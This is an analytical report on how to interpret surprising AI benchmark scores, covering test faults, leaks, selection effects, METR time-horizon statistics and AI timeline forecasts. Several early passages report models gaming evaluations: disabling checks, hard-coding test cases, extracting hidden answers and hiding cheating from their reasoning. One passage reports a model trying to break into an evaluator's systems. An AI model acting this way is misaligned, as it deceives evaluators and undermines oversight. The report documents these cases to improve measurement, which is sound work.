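Answers can also leak during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its old evaluation logs and found that GPT-5 had solved three hacking challenges by finding published solutions online. Other models satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by disabling checks in the program or adding code specific to the test cases. On a security benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a known vulnerability, but instead overwhelmed it with endless random data.

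Five tasks out of 498 make up one percentage point. Cheating had a much larger effect when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks. The model sometimes extracted hidden test information or source code containing the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

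None of the three treatments is neutral. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. METR considered none of the figures robust and relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Its conclusion therefore depended mostly on its prior, which is reasonable when a fault in the test could account for the entire surprising result.

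A score can also be too high because a developer tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to do this. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

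The scores of the identical copies had margins of about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and noise can explain the 17-point gap. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 22 points too high on average, a lead that corresponds to winning 53% of votes. Singh and colleagues report larger gains from a simulation, but their text is inconsistent, mentioning both 100 points from 10 variants and 50 points from 20. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary variance and had nothing to do with its data.

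In practice, model variants differ in quality, and choosing a better one is a real improvement if the developer then releases it. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to customers.

### The base rate depends on the model

Some models cheat far more than others, so forecasters shouldn't use the same probability of a fault for all of them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, and gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

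Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks without cheating and cheats successfully on a share c of the rest. Its score is then (40 + 60c)%.

| Model | Cheating rate | Score with an honest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 77.7% |

To reach 60%, a model would have to cheat on a third of the tasks it couldn't solve. At these rates, cheating could explain the whole surprise for Gemini 3.8 Flash but almost none of it for GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecaster might therefore set the prior probability of a fault at 30% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, where the 2% mostly covers leaks and broken scorers. After a score of 60%, the probability of a real jump would then be 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 73% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

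Small differences between the published rates mean little, because a single scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its average. The rates may also be quite different on another benchmark with different loopholes.

Attempts to cheat are also much more common than successes. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AISI examined cyber evaluations of five models and found that all of them attempted to cheat. 茄子 (2026) lists the rates in *最新安全评估报告*, which range from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Yet to AISI's knowledge, no cheating went undetected in its published results, because its staff review the transcripts by hand. So the probability that a fault inflated a score depends on the evaluator as well as the model.

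### Faults that lower scores

OpenAI also looked for faults that make scores too low. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct solutions. For example, one test imported a function by a name that never appeared in the task description. Another 26 had tests for features that weren't in the description.

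A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. A disappointing score just below that may reflect the benchmark's limits, while a score well above it is partly evidence of leaked answers, because many of the flawed tests require information that isn't in the task description.

Broken tasks can also lead models to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. The model it was testing ran code on an external service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert.

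Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits to the models' reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiments were at fault because of unsolvable puzzles and limits on output length.

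In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that with a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had scored those cases as failures. A perfect solver would also have scored zero, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and these results should not change anyone's beliefs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three.

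The other disputed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which moving a stack of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated that a model needs ten tokens to write down each move. At that rate, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the solution for thirteen. But the models started to fail at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen argued that they were cutting long answers short before they reached the limit, and reported that several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, though this last result came from only a few trials.

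Shojaee and colleagues removed the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than twelve disks from a later version of their paper. They defended the rest, noting that with eight disks the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before reaching any limit on length. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output length explained the failures by asking for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks. Faults in the test therefore explained the most dramatic failures, but the models of that time also had a real weakness.

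Technical problems lower scores too. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some answers on GPQA Diamond, while several companies that host the model allow fewer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews 164 scholarly works on coding agents and concludes that many apparent model failures come from other parts of the system.

### Results noticed because they are extreme

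People mostly discuss results that stand out, and those results tend to be less extreme when the model is tested again. Suppose forecasters predict the scores of 50 new models, with the same uncertainties as in the opening example, ± 5 points for the forecast and ± 5 for the test. Even if nothing unusual happens, the largest gap by which a model beats its forecast will be about 16 points on average. Half of that gap is typically luck in the test, so the same model would score about 8 points lower on a fresh test. This drop is called regression to the mean, and it doesn't imply that the model got worse.

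The update rule's weight of one half already removes the 8 points of expected luck, and this correction is accurate even for the most surprising of the 50 models, provided the priors are right. A developer's best result from 27 variants needs a further correction, because all 27 scores measure roughly the same capability and readers see only the highest. Readers should subtract the expected gain from selection before they update.

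Faults are also overrepresented among the extreme results that people notice. Out of 1,000 results with the 5% priors used above, 50 would involve a fault and 50 a real jump. About 20 of the faults would produce a score of 60 or more, compared with about 5 of the jumps. Someone who hears only that a model beat its forecast by at least 20 points should therefore put the chance of a fault at about 80%, rather than the 48% that would apply if they knew the score was exactly 60.

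### Which checks to run first

The most useful check takes little effort and would probably turn out differently for a jump than for a fault. Reading transcripts is usually the first step. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and a fault raised the score from 40 to 60, 20 of the 60 successes are false. Ten successful transcripts chosen at random would then include at least one false success 99% of the time. Reviewers who can recognise only half of the false successes would still find one 86% of the time. If they find none, the odds of a jump are multiplied by about 7, which raises its probability from 52% to 89%.

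Reviewers have to look at what the model did as well as its own account of it. In AISI's experiments, models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and when asked, they called it wrong less than half the time. CAISI uses a language model to search the logs and people to confirm the successful cases, which makes it practical to check thousands of runs. Memorised answers are harder to spot, because a model can just write down the correct solution. If half of all faults leave no trace in the transcripts, ten clean transcripts raise the probability of a jump only to 66%.

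Rerunning the same test is easy, but it mostly rules out noise, and a 20-point surprise is already unlikely to be noise. If an answer leaked or the scorer can be exploited, a rerun will usually produce the same high score. A rerun is much more informative if the testers change whatever they suspect, for example by blocking internet access after a high score, or by raising the token limit or switching hosts after a low one.

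Running the model on new tasks is the best test for leaks. If the jump is real, the model should solve about 60% of new tasks of the same difficulty. If leaks caused the high score, it should solve about 40%. Each success multiplies the odds that the jump is real by 60/40, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 40/60. If the model solves 12 of 20 new tasks, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. If it solves 30 of 50, they rise by a factor of about 58. Writing good tasks takes a lot of work. The new tasks may also be harder than the old ones, so testers should run an older model on both sets to compare their difficulty. This test will not reveal a flaw in the scorer if the new tasks are graded by the same one.

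A second evaluator takes the most time to arrange but can find faults that the first one missed. An outside group with its own scorer and scaffold also has no reason to select the best variant. But if it uses the same public tasks, leaked answers will raise its score too. Its result may also differ from the first because of honest differences in set-up.

There doesn't seem to be a systematic count of how often surprising results survive these checks, but there is some evidence about individual tasks. When OpenAI reviewed tasks that a strong model kept failing, only 41% were free of serious flaws. CAISI searched the SWE-bench logs and found only a handful of false successes in 498 tasks for each model, although its search could not detect memorised answers. This suggests that, before any checks, a fault in the test is more likely to explain a strong model's repeated failure on an old benchmark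 task than a typical success. But these samples are weak evidence about record scores, which people notice because they are extreme.

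## A worked case: the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On 19 December, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. The next highest estimate at the time was 173 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Many people took the new figure as a sign that progress was speeding up.

### How METR computes a time horizon

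METR first times people on its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. When there are no reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

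The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and is about 0.6 for recent Claude models. With that slope and a horizon of 5 hours, a model should solve 80% of 30-minute tasks, 72% of one-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks.

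This curve is shallow near the middle, where doubling the length of a task lowers the chance of success by only about 10 percentage points. An error of 10 points in the measured success rate therefore changes the horizon by a factor of two. METR's suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more in December 2025, and the standard error of a success rate near 50% on 14 independent tasks is 13 points. Shorter tasks also help determine the curve, but they are less informative about where it crosses 50%.

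Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, which METR gives less weight per task. A family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times. The interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new suite by resampling the old one:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the real suite. Some appear twice and others are left out.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each family, and attempts within each task.
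3. Fit the curve again and record the horizon.
4. Repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

The interval therefore covers luck in the choice of tasks and in the runs. It leaves out errors in the human times, the choice of scaffold and the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. (METR has published slightly different versions of the interval for Opus 4.5, probably because the resampling is itself random.)

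Most of the noise comes from differences between tasks, so running the same tasks more often would do little to narrow the interval. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The sceptic's objection

METR doubted the upper end of its interval. It said the suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit, and that it would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours.

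A commenter on an online forum went further and argued that people were updating too much on the 289-minute result. The commenter assumed that the larger Opus models had improved since Opus 4 at the same rate as Sonnet had from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then calculated how far Opus 4.5 was ahead of that trend on each measure.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with the schedule |
|---|---|
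| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.3 months ahead |
| SWE-bench with a simple agent | about a week behind |
| METR, average success rate | 2.4 months ahead |
| METR, 80% time horizon | about 1 month behind |
| METR, 50% time horizon | 4.5 months ahead |

The 50% horizon was the outlier. If Opus 4.5 was really only one or two months ahead, its horizon should be about 190 to 210 minutes, and the rest of the 289 minutes was probably due to chance.

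### A new suite in January

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved to new evaluation software, which had a smaller effect. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 320 minutes, and the interval narrowed to 170–729 minutes.

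GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The model was the same, so the increase came from the tasks, the set-up and random variation between runs. Opus 4.5's estimate also rose, but it fell from 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite to 1.5 times on the new one.

### The update in doublings

The first interval is lopsided in minutes, extending 179 below the estimate and 979 above. It is more even in doublings, at 1.4 below and 2.1 above, so the simple update rule works better on that scale.

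Suppose a forecaster accepted the sceptic's figure of 200 minutes, give or take half a doubling (141 to 283 minutes). The first result would change that estimate as follows.

1. The gap is log₂(289/200), or 0.53 doublings.
2. The interval is log₂(1,268/110), or 3.53 doublings wide. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the noise is ± 0.90 doublings.
3. The update weight is 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.90²), or 0.24.
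4. The estimate moves by 0.24 × 0.53, or 0.125 doublings, to 200 × 2^0.125 = 218 minutes.

For the January result, the gap is 0.68 doublings and the noise is ± 0.54. Multiplying the gap by the weight of 0.47 moves the estimate by 0.32 doublings, to 249 minutes.

The second calculation starts again from 200 minutes because the January suite contains most of the December tasks. Starting from 218 would count those tasks twice. This would raise the estimate only from 249 to 254 minutes, but it would also make the forecaster too confident.

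The width of the prior matters more than any of these details:

| Prior around 200 minutes | After the December result | After the January result |
|---|---|---|
| ± ¼ doubling | 205 | 218 |
| ± ½ doubling | 218 | 249 |
| ± 1 doubling | 245 | 288 |
| ± 2 doublings | 272 | 310 |

A forecaster who would not have been shocked by a time horizon of 100 or 400 minutes had a prior uncertainty of about one doubling in either direction, and should have moved their forecast just over halfway to METR's first estimate.

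Each interval extends less far below the estimate than above it, even when measured in doublings, and the forecaster's 200 minutes lies on the lower side. Using only the lower half of each interval to measure the noise therefore raises the answers a little, to 226 and 257 minutes.

The other refinement is to put the forecast and the result on the same scale, because part of the apparent surprise in January came from the change of suite. The sceptic's forecast of 200 minutes started from Opus 4's horizon of 86 minutes on the old suite. Opus 4's horizon on the new suite is 101 minutes, so the converted forecast is 235 minutes. The January result raises that to 271, an increase of 15%. Without the conversion, the forecast appears to rise by 24%, from 200 to 249.

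### How good was the objection?

The sceptic was right to give little weight to one estimate with such a wide interval. The gap was 0.53 doublings and the combined uncertainty was 1.03, so the surprise was only about half a unit on this report's scale. Anyone who raised their estimate from 200 to 289 minutes and drew conclusions about the pace of progress from the difference was reacting mostly to noise.

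The range of 190 to 210 minutes was too narrow, though. As a prior, it amounts to about ± 0.07 doublings, which would give METR's first result a weight of less than 1%. The comparison with other benchmarks can't justify that much confidence. It assumes that Opus and Sonnet improve at the same rate, and three of its five measures come from the same METR runs, so they aren't independent evidence.

The 50% and 80% horizons are particularly hard to treat as separate evidence, because METR reads both off one curve with two adjustable parameters. A shallower curve can raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon, which is the pattern the sceptic found odd. Other commenters pointed to a possible cause in the data. Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the tasks of 2 to 4 hours but about half of those of 4 to 16 hours, and a curve that falls as tasks get longer cannot fit that well.

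The January estimate was further from the sceptic's range but didn't rule it out, since 200 minutes is still inside the new interval. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the main developers of the time horizon method, wrote that month that he "really [had] no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours (210 minutes) or 6.5 hours.

### Overlapping intervals and a fairly sure order

On the new suite, the interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes and GPT-5's is 117 to 480. METR gave both models the same tasks, so much of the error in the two horizons cancels in a comparison. It may therefore be possible to tell which model is better even though the intervals overlap across most of their length.

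METR's bootstrap draws a separate set of tasks for each model, so the published intervals don't show this shared error. The formula for paired comparisons accounts for it if we know the correlation between the two models' errors. Those errors have standard deviations of 0.54 doublings for Opus 4.5 and 0.52 for GPT-5, and Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon is 0.58 doublings longer.

| Correlation between the errors | Uncertainty of the lead | Chance that Opus 4.5 is really ahead |
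|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 0.75 doublings | 78% |
| 0.5 | ± 0.53 doublings | 86% |
| 0.8 | ± 0.33 doublings | 96% |

METR hasn't published the correlation between the errors in different models' horizon estimates. With the new suite, the estimates rose by 7% to 55% for every re-estimated model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, as one would expect if they share much of their error. But Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 changed by half a doubling, so they don't share all of it. Kwa says only that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

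METR could measure the correlation by drawing one set of tasks in each round of the bootstrap and estimating both models' time horizons from it. The share of rounds in which Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon would be a much better guide than the two intervals to which model ranks higher.

### Few long tasks and a rigid curve

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) objected to drawing conclusions about AI timelines, or about competition between countries and companies, from so few tasks. It also criticised the curve, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an estimated horizon of 59 minutes even though the model solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours. The model solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

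Kwa accepted much of this. He wrote that the suite had enough tasks at first, but that the number was becoming a problem because it lacked long tasks for future models. He argued that METR had set out to measure a trend over several orders of magnitude, for which the exact horizon of any one model matters little. That answers criticism of the trend, but it doesn't justify updating heavily on one model's result.

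The extra long tasks in January also had a weakness, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and the other 26 times were estimates.

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR listed the main sources of uncertainty and tried to put a size on each.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | often a factor of 2 either way; already in the intervals |
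| Shape of the success curve | reasonable alternatives lower it by up to 35% |
| Using only private tasks | usually little change, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, plausibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| More complex statistical models | unclear |

The choice of tasks is the largest source of error, and it can push the estimated horizon in either direction. Most of the other sources lower the estimate for the strongest models. A forecaster should adjust the estimate for a known bias, not just widen the interval.

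Because of the bias from the curve, a model's estimated time horizon can fall when the model succeeds on more tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures by a strong model, so the fit becomes shallower to accommodate them, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

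Errors in the task lengths can also inflate a model's time horizon. Barry estimates that 80% of the time, one person's completion time is within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and an expert's guess is within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. A model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. When Barry capped all lengths at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%.

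METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, which until 3 March 2026 penalized steep curves and so raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 fell by that much, from 320 to 256 minutes, a forecaster whose prior was centered on 200 minutes, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, would end up at 224 minutes instead of 249. That 25-minute difference would be larger than the 18-minute update that the December result had justified.

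### Is every doubling equally hard?

Updating in doublings assumes that going from 3 to 30 minutes is as big an improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that can bend to fit the data.

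The result is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15, so a prior of half a doubling is too narrow for a model in this region.

One of their two statistical models also estimates the difficulty of each task directly, as item response theory does, and allows for similar results within a family and between repeated runs. The runs are far from independent. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at one task are all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

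Both new models predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR-style curves did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance for most individual AI models and was clear only in the pooled data. It was largest for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

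Opus 4.5 is well beyond the flat region. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the calculation above still holds. It would be less reliable for a model with a horizon of several days. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than any in the suite, and a straight-line fit would not reveal this.

They also found that the rescaled ability estimates from their item response model match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons do. METR's figures seem to rank models well by ability, even where the conversion to minutes is wrong.

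### From Opus 4.6 to the new tasks of November 2026

The benefit of the larger suite did not last. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The noise was ± 0.93 doublings, slightly more than for the first estimate of Opus 4.5. METR had more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the new model solved so many of them that few were left for measuring the limit of its ability. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally either.

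A handful of tasks strongly influenced the estimate for Opus 4.6, which fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the public tasks. Barry traced almost all of the difference to RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at this kind of optimisation work, so the high scores were probably real. But a suite with fewer such tasks would have given a much lower horizon.

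In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol an interval of 5 to 40 hours, even when counting the model's cheating as failure.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's update adds harder tasks, which METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A longer horizon on the new tasks could therefore reflect the change of tasks as well as better models. GPT-5's measured horizon rose 55%, or 0.63 doublings, in January even though the model had not changed. A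 forecast made on the old suite needs converting before it can be compared with a result on the new one, ideally using models that METR has run on both.

The update also included open-ended tasks that depend on judgement, where results were weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate the best recent evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A long time horizon should raise estimates of a model's research judgement by less than it raises estimates of its coding ability.

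METR's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) included it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, which widened the intervals by 14%. Applying the same widening to the January result for Opus 4.5 lowers the update weight from 0.47 to 0.40 and the estimate from 249 to 242 minutes, so ordinary errors in the human times matter little.

METR's decision to ignore failed human attempts matters more. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the times from successful attempts probably underestimate how long it takes. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. Kwa had explained that METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. This correction would roughly cancel Barry's 30% reduction for errors in task lengths if both were right.

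A systematic error is the most serious possibility. People's speeds typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.3, and if the people METR timed were all that much faster or all that much slower, every horizon would be wrong by the same factor. ErnestScribbler found that such errors barely affect the measured growth rate, because they shift the horizons of old and new models together. They also mostly cancel when a forecaster predicts a new model's horizon from those of earlier models on the same suite, as in the calculation for Opus 4.5. But the full error remains when an employer reads 320 minutes as more than half a day of a particular engineer's work. If the error were a factor of 2.3, the true figure could be as low as 139 minutes or as high as 736.

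## From one result to a forecast

A surprising result bears on both how capable the tested model is and how fast models are improving. A company choosing a model today needs to know only the first. A forecast for several years ahead depends mostly on the rate of improvement, and one result provides little evidence about that.

### What one result does to a trend

Suppose ten models came out three months apart, and their time horizons doubled exactly every six months. An eleventh model, three months later, has a horizon one full doubling above that line. Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so its slope is the number of doublings per month. With the standard method, least squares, the new result changes the slope by

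s × (t − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here s is how far the new result is from the old line, in doublings, t is its date in months, t̄ is the average date of all eleven results, and the sum runs over all eleven dates. The new result comes 15 months after the average date, and the sum is 990. The slope therefore rises by 15/990, or 0.015, from 0.167 to 0.182 doublings per month, and the doubling time falls from 6 months to 5.5.

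The line also rises by a third of a doubling at the date of the new result. A milestone that was ten doublings, or 60 months, away is now 53 months away. The higher level accounts for about two months of that seven-month reduction, and the faster pace accounts for about five.

This fit assumes a constant pace. A forecaster who suspects that the pace has changed recently can leave out the older results, and the same surprise then has a much larger effect on the forecast.

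| Results in the fit | New doubling time | Months to the milestone | Doubling times that noise alone would typically give |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 5.5 months | 53 | 5.5 to 6.6 months |
| Last five | 4.3 months | 40 | 4.6 to 8.8 months |
| Last three | 3.0 months | 28 | 3.5 to 20 months |

The last column assumes a true doubling time of six months and noise of ±0.5 doublings per result, about the same as in METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. A fit to three results reacts quickly to a real change, but also to almost anything else that shifts a result, including noise.

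A forecaster can also allow for a change by treating it as a hypothesis. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the pace doubled just after the tenth result. If it did, the eleventh should land half a doubling above the old line. With the same noise, a result one doubling above the line is 4.5 times as probable under the faster pace as under the old one, so observing it raises the 20% to 53%. The expected doubling time falls from 5.4 months to 4.4.

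The result could also be a one-off jump, after which models improve at the old pace. If the forecaster had also given 10% to a jump of one doubling, the probability of a faster pace would rise only to 38%. The next result, three months later, wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a horizon one doubling above the old line. Their predictions don't differ by a full doubling until nine months after the surprise.

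### Growth curves that fit equally well

The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, using item response theory and four possible growth curves. All four curves fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The table shows when each curve reaches tasks that take a person one month and tasks that take 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

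| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, speeding up | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either length. The post also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a definite date, but the data did not change the beliefs about that date.

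With steady doubling, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A result that raises the whole line by one doubling would therefore bring the 125-year date forward by about four months, while switching to the quadratic curve brings it forward by two and a half years. A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour steady doubling or slightly faster growth. When the author added the older data, the curves still fit about equally well.

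Errors in METR's human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time more. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can also distort a trend, because horizons can appear to grow faster as they pass through it even when ability is not improving faster.

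### How forecasters revised their views

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published a forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest METR had reported so far was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she forecast a higher number because growth might have sped up.

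Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra said her software forecasts had been much too conservative. She guessed that agents' time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could still be measured.

The horizon estimate alone does not justify such a large revision. Cotra's January median implied a doubling about every 5.7 months, which gives 6.5 hours for a model released at the same time as Opus 4.6. Twelve hours is 0.9 doublings higher, which is about as large as the noise in the estimate. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling every 3.5 months. She therefore accepted the new level in full and also assumed a much faster pace.

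She had other reasons, though. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra argued that very long projects are often bundles of shorter ones. If so, an agent that can do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, and horizons could grow faster than exponentially. She doubted that this would fully work, because breaking up a project well is itself a long task.

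She ended up back at her original 10% probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters had told her it seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it again seemed about right to her.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. That is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her second, but it is a poor test of either because the tasks changed. Kinniment and colleagues also estimated that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, almost exactly the pace her revised forecast required.

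The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Opus 4.6 contributed to these changes as a new data point and as support for a shorter doubling time (4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5). It also led Kokotajlo to lower the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. Adjusting several inputs in response to one model risks counting the same evidence more than once.

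By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's forecast had moved by more than two years in under three months.

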